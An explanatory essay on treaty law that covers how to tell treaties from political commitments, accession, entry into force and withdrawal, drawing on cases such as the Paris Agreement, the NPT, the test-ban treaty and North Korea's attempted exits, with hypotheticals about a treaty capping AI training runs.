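It is uncertain whether the Commission will publish its own word list. Forteau records that some states, including Türkiye, raised the possibility of a list of specific terms or model clauses. Malaysia opposed such ideas because standard wording could limit states' room for manoeuvre. This objection has some merit, because if every foreign ministry had the same list, a government that used "shall" in a political commitment, perhaps to show its public that it was serious, would be more likely to create a treaty by accident.

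### One verb in the Paris Agreement

The most famous dispute over a verb arose in December 2015, on the last day of the Paris climate conference. Article 4(4) of the final draft of the Paris Agreement provided that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. Earlier versions had used "should". When American lawyers noticed the change, Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept it.

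The Obama administration planned to join the agreement without a Senate vote, which it expected to lose. It argued that the president could do this partly because the agreement would not impose a new legal duty to meet emissions targets. A binding obligation to adopt such targets would have weakened that argument considerably. The French presidency treated the binding wording as a mistake. A UN climate secretariat official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

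The Paris Agreement is a treaty whichever verb Article 4(4) uses, although people sometimes tell this story as if the verb had decided the matter. The agreement has provisions on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal, and under Article 4(2) each party "shall" prepare and communicate a national climate plan. The change of verb affected only what Article 4(4) requires of developed countries. That paragraph is a recommendation to them within a binding treaty.

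Consistent use of "shall" is some evidence that the states meant to be bound by a text whose status is uncertain. Once a text is known to be a treaty, its verbs help show which provisions are obligations.

### Dispute settlement and registration

A clause that sends disputes to a court or an arbitral tribunal is one of the better indicators that a text is a treaty. Judges and arbitrators apply law, so governments have little reason to submit a promise to them if they don't want it to have legal force. For this reason, drafters of political commitments often provide that the participants will settle differences only by consulting each other.

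A dispute procedure that stops short of a court is much weaker evidence that a text is a treaty than one that leads to a court. Many treaties provide only for consultations, and the Iran nuclear deal had an elaborate complaints procedure even though the US government considered the deal a political commitment.

Registration is a weaker indicator of treaty status than it looks. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires UN members to register their treaties, a response to the secret treaties of the period before the First World War, and the UN Secretariat publishes the treaties it registers. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before a UN organ, including the ICJ, but the treaty remains binding, as the ICJ confirmed in *Qatar v. Bahrain*. The text of Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant was harsher: no treaty was binding until the League's Secretariat had registered it.

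Registering a political commitment does not turn it into a treaty either. The UN Secretariat generally defers to the submitting state's view of whether a text is a treaty. It also publishes a standing note in the *Treaty Series* explaining that registration does not give a text a status it did not already have.

Since one party can register a text without asking the others, registration mainly shows what that government thought, or wanted others to think. Registration is better evidence if the other side learns of it and doesn't object, as happened for almost five years in *Somalia v. Kenya*. A text may go unregistered only because an official forgot.

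An agreed bar on registration is much stronger evidence that a text is not a treaty, because every signatory has accepted it. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, repeat the Helsinki formula almost word for word. They direct the US government to send a copy to the UN Secretary-General and state that the text is not eligible for registration under Article 102. The opening section already describes the accords as a political commitment, so the bar on registration only confirms that status.

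### Treaties without final clauses

A text can be a treaty without final clauses. Governments can make treaties by exchanging diplomatic notes, which can be very short and contain no such clauses. Under Article 13 of the Vienna Convention, states can consent to be bound through such an exchange.

In one of the most important such exchanges, on 2 September 1940, the British ambassador in Washington, Lord Lothian, sent Secretary of State Cordell Hull a note offering the United States 99-year leases on sites for naval and air bases in Britain's Atlantic and Caribbean territories. Hull accepted the same day and promised fifty old destroyers in return. The notes contain no clauses on ratification, accession, entry into force or withdrawal, and the promises to lease the bases and transfer the ships use "will", which Aust lists as non-binding wording. But the governments were exchanging warships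 for the use of territory during a war, and neither could have supposed that the other was free to keep what it had received without giving what it had promised.

Many exchanges of notes have one final clause, which says that the two notes "shall constitute an agreement" and gives the date it enters into force. They usually have no accession clause, because a deal between two governments about particular bases has no place for a third. The example is therefore limited evidence about treaties meant for the whole world, which would be much odder without a way to join.

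Even large agreements that are undoubtedly treaties can lack some of these clauses, however. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention has a clause on accession but none on withdrawal, and it does not require its parties to pass any particular domestic laws.

### Political commitments with final clauses

Final clauses are not enough to make a text a treaty either. Under the *Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, which took effect in 1982, the maritime authorities of European countries, and later Canada, coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Its final clauses allow another country's maritime authority to join with the consent of the existing members, and any member to withdraw by notifying the others in writing, but the memorandum is generally regarded as non-binding.

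The memorandum's wording mostly fits Aust's list for non-binding texts. Its members are "Authorities", and each "will" maintain an effective system of inspection. They check whether ships comply with existing treaties on safety and pollution, so the standards bind the states that have joined those treaties even though the memorandum is not binding. An EU directive has also made such inspections compulsory for member states, so an inspector in Rotterdam may be carrying out a legal duty that does not come from the memorandum.

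The fact that maritime authorities, not states, signed the memorandum does not by itself rule out its being a treaty. A ministry or agency can sometimes bind its state, and the Commission's draft conclusion 3 expressly covers agreements that organs and agencies of a state enter into. In any case, the Artemis Accords were open to states themselves. Under their closing section, any state that wants to join after the first signing can submit its signature to the US government, which keeps the original text. The Accords therefore have a joining clause and something like a depositary, although they are openly a political commitment.

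The wording of a final clause may therefore be better evidence that an agreement is binding than the clause's presence. The ICJ counted the words "shall enter into force" in the Somali memorandum as a sign of legal force. It would probably have given less weight to "will take effect", although both phrases state when the arrangement starts.

### What each of the three clauses proves

An accession clause is weak evidence that an agreement is a treaty, because any group that expects new members needs a rule for admitting them, whether or not its rules are law. The evidence is stronger if a state has to deposit an instrument of accession. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention lists accession among the ways states consent to be bound, and a government that wanted only a political commitment would have little reason to use that procedure. A ratification clause is stronger evidence still, because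 it gives governments time to obtain approval at home before they take on a legal obligation, which a political commitment does not create.

Accession also makes intention harder to determine. The Drafting Committee considered limiting the disclaimer rule to what the participants intended when they adopted the text, but Fife reported the concern that states joining later may not share that intention. A clear statement of the text's status is therefore especially useful in an agreement open to such states, which may know little about the negotiations.

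An implementation provision is also weak evidence if it contains only a general promise to carry out the text, since the Helsinki Final Act contains such a promise too. Even detailed provisions can be non-binding. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes recommendations on which acts countries should make crimes and what powers their investigators should have. Governments around the world have rewritten their laws to comply, but the recommendations are not a treaty. An implementation provision is more persuasive when it is phrased as an obligation, for instance that each party "shall" enact criminal penalties by a fixed date. But much of that evidence comes from the verb, and a similar verb would be about as persuasive in any other important provision.

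A withdrawal clause is usually better evidence that an agreement is a treaty than an accession or implementation clause. A state can abandon a political commitment at any time without breaking international law. If governments nevertheless require a year's notice, they presumably expect a departing state to keep its promises during that year, which makes most sense if those promises are legal obligations. The inference is stronger if the clause limits the grounds for leaving or keeps a state responsible for what it did before it left.

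But the Paris Memorandum shows that the inference can be wrong. Maritime authorities that share inspection records and divide up the work have a practical reason to want notice before one of them leaves, even if none is legally obliged to stay. Some exit clauses are evidence against a treaty. A clause that lets a participant "discontinue" its cooperation whenever it likes gives it no freedom that it would lack under a political commitment, and the word "discontinue" suggests that the drafters were avoiding treaty language.

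## What does an accession clause do, and what happens without one?

An accession clause is weak evidence that a text is a treaty, but it strongly affects which states can join later. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention lets states consent to a treaty by signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession or any other means they agree on. Acceptance and approval have the same effect as ratification and differ from it mainly in name.

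Under Articles 12 to 14 of the Vienna Convention, how a state consents to be bound depends on what the treaty provides or what the negotiating states agreed. There is no default rule for a treaty that does not specify whether signature is enough. When a delegate signs a treaty deposited with the UN without confirming in writing what the signature means, the Secretary-General's staff assume the state still has to ratify, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters.

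Accession has the same effect as ratification, but an acceding state has often had no part in writing the text. It takes on the obligations in one step, without the interim period between signature and ratification.

Treaties differ on when accession can begin. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change was open for signature until 15 March 1999 and for accession from the next day. Disarmament treaties often allow accession only after entry into force. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines has no such restriction, and Equatorial Guinea acceded while the convention was still open for signature. If a state sends its document too early, the Secretary-General holds it until the treaty allows accession and does not count it towards entry into force before then.

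### Joining a treaty that has no accession clause

Article 15 of the Vienna Convention gives an outside state three routes to accession:

- The treaty itself allows that state to accede.
- There is other evidence that the negotiating states agreed it could accede, for example in the conference records.
- All the parties agree later to let it accede.

A treaty without an accession clause is still a treaty. But unless the negotiators arranged some other way to allow accession, a new state can accede only if all the existing parties agree, so any one of them can keep it out.

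Treaties between two states are normally closed. New START, which limited US and Russian deployed strategic nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, had no accession clause. China could have joined if both parties had agreed, but the terms would have made little sense for it, because the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads suited two arsenals of similar size and was far more than China had. When the first Trump administration tried to bring China into nuclear arms control in 2020, it invited Beijing to talks on a new agreement.

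### Open treaties and treaties by invitation

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is at the other extreme. Article IX opens the treaty "to all States for signature" and lets any state that did not sign before entry into force accede at any time (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). China and France acceded under this clause in 1992.

A treaty open to all states can offer them different terms. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China and France qualified, so they could accede and keep their weapons. India, which first tested in 1974, can accede only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it would have to give up its arsenal.

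Many treaties fall between these extremes because the existing members control admission. A 2003 agreement on railways in the Arab Mashreq, the eastern part of the Arab world, is open to the members of a UN regional commission. Other states need the approval of every commission member that is a party to the agreement. Applicants to the World Trade Organization negotiate their own terms of entry, which two-thirds of the members must approve. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, states that are outside the organisation and did not help negotiate the treaty can join by invitation.

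Admission by invitation lets the members bargain with an applicant or keep out one they distrust. But it can defeat the purpose of a treaty that depends on wide membership, since one hostile member may be able to exclude a state whose participation the other members need.

### Who counts as a state?

If a clause admits "all States", someone has to decide which entities are states. During the Cold War, governments disagreed about whether East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam were states. The UN Secretary-General repeatedly said that he had no authority to settle such questions.

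The NPT avoided the problem by having three depositaries: the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. A government could deposit its ratification in whichever of the three capitals recognised it. For example, East Germany could deposit in Moscow and Taiwan in Washington. The United Nations handbook explains that negotiators used joint depositaries when they wanted universal participation but could not acknowledge certain governments. The Secretary-General now refuses to share the role, partly because depositaries may follow different practices.

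Other treaties used the "Vienna formula", a version of which appears in the Vienna Convention itself. It admits members of the UN or its specialised agencies, parties to the ICJ's Statute, and any other state the General Assembly invites. The formula gave depositaries a list to check, but it could exclude some states. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) mentions entities that appeared to be states but could not join the UN because a permanent member of the Security Council opposed them. Some could still qualify by joining a specialised agency such as the World Health Organization.

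In December 1973, the General Assembly agreed that the Secretary-General should follow the Assembly's practice when applying an "all States" clause and ask for its opinion where advisable. This made the Vienna formula largely unnecessary, although drafters kept using it.

Rules on which states may join a treaty caused trouble again after the break-up of Yugoslavia. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, made up of Serbia and Montenegro, claimed to be the same state as the old socialist federation, a founding member of the UN. On that basis it signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and ratified it in 1997. In 2000 it gave up the claim and entered the UN as a new member. The Secretary-General then treated the signature and ratification as void, because the country had not been a member of the UN or of a specialised agency when it made them. It therefore had to accede to the convention in March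 2001.

### Taiwan's nuclear safeguards

Taiwan cannot use an accession clause in any treaty deposited with the UN. The General Assembly recognised the People's Republic of China as China's only legitimate representative in October 1971, and the Secretary-General does not accept treaty documents from Taiwan.

Taiwan's government, as the Republic of China, was among the first to join the NPT. According to NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear security, it stopped being a party after losing its UN seat. The United States, which holds its ratification, has still regarded the authorities in Taiwan as bound by the treaty's obligations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, continues to inspect Taiwan's facilities, although Taiwan is no longer a member of the agency.

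Two agreements provide for these inspections. The first covers a research reactor and entered into force on 13 October 1969 (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, 1969). The second, reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/158*, is between the IAEA, the government of the Republic of China and the United States. According to Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, American inspectors did the work under a 1955 cooperation agreement until the three-way agreement transferred it to the IAEA.

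The commission dates that agreement to 1964, while NTI dates it to 1971. The 1971 date fits the IAEA's numbering better, because circular 133 came out in October 1969 and this agreement is in circular 158. The 1964 date probably belongs to an earlier three-way agreement.

This arrangement works because Taiwan agreed directly with willing partners, so no depositary had to decide whether Taiwan was a state. It is a useful precedent for frontier AI because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and could not accede to a UN-deposited treaty that restricted them.

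### When a treaty enters into force

Most of a treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, but under Article 24(4) of the Vienna Convention, the final clauses on joining apply as soon as the states adopt the text. Otherwise no state could rely on a ratification clause until enough states had ratified.

Under Article 24(2), a treaty enters into force only once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound by it, unless the treaty sets another condition or those states have agreed on one elsewhere. A negotiating state is one that took part in both drawing up and adopting the text.

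Suppose three states, A, B and C, negotiate a limit on the size of AI training runs. All three adopt and sign the text, which requires ratification but has no clause on entry into force. A ratifies in March and B in June, but C's parliament votes against it. Because only two of the three states have consented, the treaty is not in force. A and B are contracting states but not yet parties, so neither can accuse the other of breaching the limit.

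A and B cannot solve this by themselves under the existing text, because agreeing on a different condition requires all the negotiating states, including C. A fourth state, D, cannot supply the missing consent because it did not negotiate the treaty. If there is also no accession clause, D may be unable to join at all. The treaty has no parties yet that could agree to admit D, so D would need the agreement of the negotiating states, including C. The simplest solution is for A and B to conclude a new treaty with the same terms.

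If the original text had included one sentence providing for entry into force thirty days after the second ratification, the treaty would have bound A and B from July. If C had left the talks before the treaty was adopted, two ratifications would have been enough even without that sentence, because C would not have been a negotiating state.

The default rule suits small groups whose members will accept limits only if all the others do. It is impractical for large conferences, and according to the United Nations handbook, it has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General.

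### Choosing a trigger

Most large treaties enter into force after a fixed number of ratifications or accessions. A 1956 convention against slavery needed two, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. Such treaties usually take effect between thirty days and a year after the last required ratification or accession, which gives governments time to pass the necessary laws.

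A treaty that needs few parties can enter into force quickly, but perhaps without the states that matter most. In the example above, a treaty between A and B would achieve little if C had most of the world's large data centres. Drafters can therefore add a condition about which states must join. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No single country could block the protocol alone, but the United States' refusal to join made Russia's ratification almost essential. The protocol entered into force in 2005, after Russia ratified it.

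The NPT required ratification by three named depositary governments and forty other signatories before it could enter into force, which it did on 5 March 1970, according to the notification in the IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. This requirement worked because all three named governments wanted the treaty.

### The test-ban treaty's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty goes much further. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors.

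The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. A July 2026 factsheet from its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO (2026), lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Of the 44 named states, 35 have ratified it. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have not, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either.

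The number of ratifications can also fall. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

The argument for this trigger was that a test ban would be worth much less without the states able to build nuclear weapons, and that none of them would want to give up testing while a rival could still test. But the trigger also gave a veto to governments that opposed the treaty. India announced in June 1996 that it would not sign the text as it stood, and the drafters still made its ratification a condition. If the treaty had required ratification by any sixty states, it would have been in force long ago, but it would not have bound the nine missing states.

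If the treaty has not entered into force after three years, the states that have ratified it can call a conference on how to speed up ratification, and again every year after that. The conference works by consensus and may recommend diplomatic measures, but it cannot waive the condition. The accession clause, Article XIII, has had no effect so far because it applies only after entry into force, so a state that wants to join today has to sign and ratify.

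Although the treaty is not in force, the CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, and more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are running. These facilities detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

### What signatories owe in the meantime

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory has an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which is much weaker than a duty to perform the treaty. For example, if a treaty required each state to halve its stock of AI chips, a signatory would not have to start cutting before the treaty entered into force. But if the treaty capped each state's stock at its level on the day the treaty entered into force, a signatory that tripled its stock beforehand would probably violate Article 18, because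 the increase would make the cap nearly meaningless.

The United States and Israel ended this duty for the Rome Statute in 2002 by notifying the UN that they did not intend to become parties. If state C in the earlier example did the same, it would no longer have the duty under Article 18. A and B would probably soon be free of it too, because a state that has consented to a treaty has the duty only while entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The article does not define an undue delay.

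Testing a nuclear weapon would be the obvious way to defeat the test-ban treaty's purpose. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, including the United States, Russia and China, said in a joint statement in 2016 that a nuclear explosion would have that effect. Russia has revoked its ratification but remains a signatory, so it still has the interim duty unless it makes clear that it will not join.

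The CTBTO counts ten occasions on which states have tested since the treaty opened for signature, all of them by India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three named states that never signed. This is weak evidence that Article 18 restrains signatories, because the five nuclear-weapon states had all stopped testing for their own reasons before the treaty opened for signature.

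## What does a withdrawal clause do, and what happens without one?

A withdrawal clause can make a party wait before giving notice, keep it bound for some time afterwards or require it to give reasons. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party can leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting any states that have ratified the treaty but are not yet bound by it.

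A government that tries to leave a treaty without following the rules for withdrawal is still a party, as Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties*, and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations. A treaty between two states ends when one of them leaves, but a multilateral treaty continues among the remaining parties. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. For example, a 1952 convention on women's political rights ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties.

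### Treaties without a withdrawal clause

Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no provision on termination or withdrawal cannot leave on its own unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In either case it must give at least twelve months' notice.

The rule was a compromise. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who led the International Law Commission's work on treaties in the 1950s, assumed that a treaty without an exit clause could end only by agreement, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. In 1963 his successor, Sir Humphrey Waldock, proposed two lists of treaties, those that states could leave and those they could not. Under his proposal, states could leave trade agreements, military alliances and technical cooperation treaties, but not boundary, peace or disarmament treaties. The Commission was divided over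 the lists, and Article 56 contains neither. At the Vienna conference, the British delegate introduced the exception based on a treaty's nature and said it was for treaties that were "intrinsically temporary in character".

Waldock's lists are still a useful guide to what that exception might cover. A treaty that capped AI training runs would resemble a disarmament treaty more than a trade agreement, so a state that wanted to leave would probably need the other parties' consent. The state could argue that any cap on such a fast-changing technology was temporary by nature, but then it would have to explain why the negotiators had not given the treaty an end date.

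The ICJ took a strict view in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build them jointly. The treaty had no termination provision, and the Court saw no sign that the two governments had meant to allow withdrawal. The long-lasting joint investment they had set up suggested the opposite.

A fixed term can also keep a state in a treaty. A party to a ten-year treaty with no withdrawal clause cannot leave before the ten years are over, according to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005).

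Leaving out a withdrawal clause therefore usually makes a treaty harder to leave. In a political commitment, the omission makes no legal difference because participants are free to leave anyway. The US government took this view of its 2018 departure from the Iran nuclear deal. A reader can't judge from a missing withdrawal clause how firmly states have committed themselves without knowing whether the text is a treaty.

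### North Korea and the human rights covenant

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which protects rights such as free expression and a fair trial, has no withdrawal clause. On 21 August 1997, a UN sub-commission on discrimination and minorities adopted a resolution criticising North Korea. Two days later, the country's foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General that his government was leaving the covenant. He claimed a right of self-defence that would "not be subject to any restriction from either international rules or procedures". The letter was the first notice of withdrawal since the covenant entered into force in 1976, according to Evatt's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*.

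The UN's lawyers replied with a memorandum, which the Secretary-General later sent to the other parties with the United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997). North Korea was not a party to the Vienna Convention, which in any case does not apply to treaties concluded before it entered into force, so the lawyers applied the Convention's rules as customary law.

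The lawyers first looked for evidence that the covenant's negotiators had intended to allow withdrawal. The negotiators had written an exit clause into the covenant's Optional Protocol, a separate treaty on individual complaints that they negotiated at the same time. A UN convention on racial discrimination from the year before also had one. The lawyers concluded that the negotiators had left the clause out of the covenant on purpose.

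They then argued that human rights treaties do not by their nature imply a right to leave, because such treaties express universal values that states should not be able to abandon. This is less convincing, since states had put exit clauses in several human rights treaties, including the two the lawyers had just cited. But those clauses make the covenant's lack of one stand out more, which strengthens the argument from intention, so the argument from universal values adds little.

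The lawyers also noted that North Korea had not claimed any fundamental change of circumstances. That meant it could withdraw only if all the other parties, well over a hundred of them, consented. North Korea answered in October that it had no difficulties with the covenant itself and had left because hostile forces were abusing it. It wanted the resolution declared void.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, reached the same result in late 1997 in *CCPR General Comment No. 26*, which applies the test in Article 56 as customary law. The committee also considered the lack of a withdrawal clause deliberate, and added that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, who keep them when the government changes. Helfer describes the committee as relying on Article 56 and the Secretary-General as relying on Article 54. The difference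 is smaller than that suggests, because the UN lawyers' memorandum examines both exceptions in Article 56 before it turns to consent under Article 54.

Neither reply was a binding judgment. At least one party, Denmark, formally told the Secretary-General that it agreed with him and did not consent to the withdrawal. North Korea resumed its dealings with the committee in late 1999, submitted a long-overdue report in 2000 and took part in the committee's examination of it the following year. However, 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea's Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021) notes that the country never officially took back its notice. The presumption against exit kept North Korea in the covenant, but there is little sign that this improved the country's treatment of its citizens.

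Other governments have tried to leave treaties with no exit clause. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. They came back within a few years, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and often paid part of the dues for the period they missed. Some scholars treat this pattern as evidence that custom forbids such exits. Helfer instead concludes that barring exit may not be the best way to keep states cooperating, because a government under enough pressure will leave anyway.

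### Waiting periods and notice

Most withdrawal clauses do not require reasons. The usual notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs naming the treaty and the date of departure, and the most common notice periods are six and twelve months. The terms vary a good deal:

| Treaty | Condition for leaving | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles of the International Monetary Fund | none | none |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | threat to supreme interests | 3 months |
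| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ended 2002) | threat to supreme interests | 6 months |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | threat to supreme interests | 6 months |
| Anti-personnel mine ban convention | full explanation of reasons | 6 months, or longer for a state at war |
| Rome Statute | none | 1 year |
| Paris Agreement | three years as a party | 1 year |
| Treaty with no withdrawal clause (Article 56) | parties' intention or nature of the treaty | at least 12 months |

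The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the agreement's three-year waiting period delayed only the first exit. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave, but Article 28 does not let a party give notice of withdrawal until the agreement has been in force for it for three years. The government gave notice on 4 November 2019, the earliest date allowed, and the exit took effect a year later, on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. President Biden rejoined as soon as he took office, and the United States was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023).

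On his return to office in January 2025, Trump ordered a second withdrawal. The three-year waiting period had passed, so the United States only had to give a year's notice, and it left on 27 January 2026. The first withdrawal had taken nearly three and a half years. IDDRI, a French research institute, reviewed the American withdrawals announced up to January 2026 and found that no other state had yet followed the United States out of the agreement.

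### The "supreme interests" clause

Arms control treaties are unusual in generally requiring a reason for withdrawal. The standard wording goes back to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Many of these treaties also require the party to describe the events in its notice.

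The words "if it decides" make this condition easier to meet than it sounds. Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, pointed out in 1972 that the withdrawing party alone judges whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty and whether they threaten its own supreme interests.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had such a clause. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attack by terrorists or hostile states. Critics could object that the September 11 attackers had used airliners, not missiles. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances. The treaty ended in June 2002.

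The clause still has some practical effect. A government must state its reasons publicly, and the notice period gives the other parties time to negotiate or prepare. Under Article X of the NPT, the withdrawing state must also notify the UN Security Council, which can respond if it regards the departure as a threat to peace.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea acceded to the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. On 12 March North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal, citing the agency's demand and joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with American diplomats.

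Nearly ten years later, on 10 January 2003, North Korea declared that the suspension was over. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but it does not mention pausing one. North Korea is probably best treated as having revoked its notice in 1993, which meant it had to give three months' notice again. Otherwise, a state could serve most of its notice period once and then keep the right to leave almost immediately. On that reading, North Korea left in April 2003 at the earliest. Some governments doubt that its withdrawal was valid.

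The other parties have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chair avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself, neither displaying it nor removing it. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council then demanded that it retract its announcement of withdrawal, without ruling on the announcement's validity.

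Within six years, the same government tried to leave one treaty without an exit clause and another with one. It failed to leave the human rights covenant, which had no exit clause, so the UN could keep asking it for reports. The NPT's exit clause gave it a lawful way to end its duty not to build nuclear weapons and the inspections its treaty membership required.

### Leaving the mine ban before a war

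To withdraw from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, a party must give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons. Under Article 20, if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. This prevents a government from leaving during a war, when it is most tempted to lay mines and the ban matters most. The 1949 Geneva Conventions have a similar rule.

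Five countries bordering Russia left the convention over the threat of a Russian attack. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. None was at war when its six-month notice period ended, so the three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

The wartime rule may have encouraged them to withdraw early. A government that fears an invasion knows it cannot leave once the invasion begins, so it has a reason to leave while still at peace. Although the rule strengthens the ban for states already fighting, it may weaken it for states that expect to fight.

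Article 20 did not allow Ukraine to leave because it was already at war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. Several parties objected that the convention does not allow this. If Ukraine could get out of its obligations by calling the step a suspension, the wartime rule would have little effect.

### What survives withdrawal

A departing state must keep performing the treaty throughout the notice period. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention then releases the state from future performance, but withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty earlier. The state also remains responsible for breaches before it left. Customary law continues to bind it, so a state that withdrew from the Genocide Convention would still be prohibited from committing genocide.

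The Philippines left the Rome Statute in March 2019, a year after it gave notice, while the International Criminal Court was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 on a warrant from the court and sent him to The Hague. The warrant covered crimes allegedly committed up to the day before the withdrawal took effect.

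A withdrawal clause can also extend a treaty's protection beyond a state's exit. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector, existing investments stay protected for twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left at the start of 2016, and a British oil company sued it under the treaty in 2017 over a refused drilling permit. In 2022 the arbitrators ordered Italy to pay about €190 million, but a review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one arbitrator's appointment.

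### Breach and changed circumstances

A state can also stop performing a treaty because another party has broken it. Unlike withdrawal, this does not require the state to wait out a notice period in the treaty, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does require a material breach, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose.

In a treaty between two states, the injured state may suspend the treaty or end it. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties can do either if they agree unanimously. One party acting alone can suspend the treaty towards the violator if the breach specially affects that party, or towards everyone if the breach radically changes every party's position. Suppose several states agree not to train AI systems above a certain size and one secretly does so. If each state had accepted the limit only because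 its rivals did, the others could argue that the breach had radically changed every party's position, and could suspend their own obligations without leaving the treaty.

The United States used both routes in 2019 to leave a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range land-based missiles. It accused Russia, which had taken over the Soviet obligations, of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations because of the alleged breach and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause. The suspension was lawful only if Russia had committed a material breach, but the withdrawal did not depend on proving one, and it ended the treaty on 2 August.

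Article 62 allows a party to withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances only if three conditions are met. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke the article if its own breach caused the change or if the treaty establishes a boundary.

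Hungary relied on changed circumstances in the Danube case, pointing to the end of communism, the project's declining profitability and new environmental knowledge. The ICJ rejected the argument and said the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. It did not think new environmental knowledge had been completely unforeseen. A party to an AI treaty would have the same difficulty if it argued that systems had become far more capable since it joined, because the negotiators would almost certainly have expected that.

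Ukraine would also have trouble invoking Article 62. Russia's full-scale invasion was a fundamental change, but parties to the mine ban promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons, so it is hard to argue that peace was an essential basis of their consent.

### How common are exit clauses and exits?

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements registered with the UN. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of them had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found withdrawal clauses in nearly 90 per cent. Even on that higher figure, more than one treaty in ten had no such clause, so its absence is only weak evidence that a text is a political commitment.

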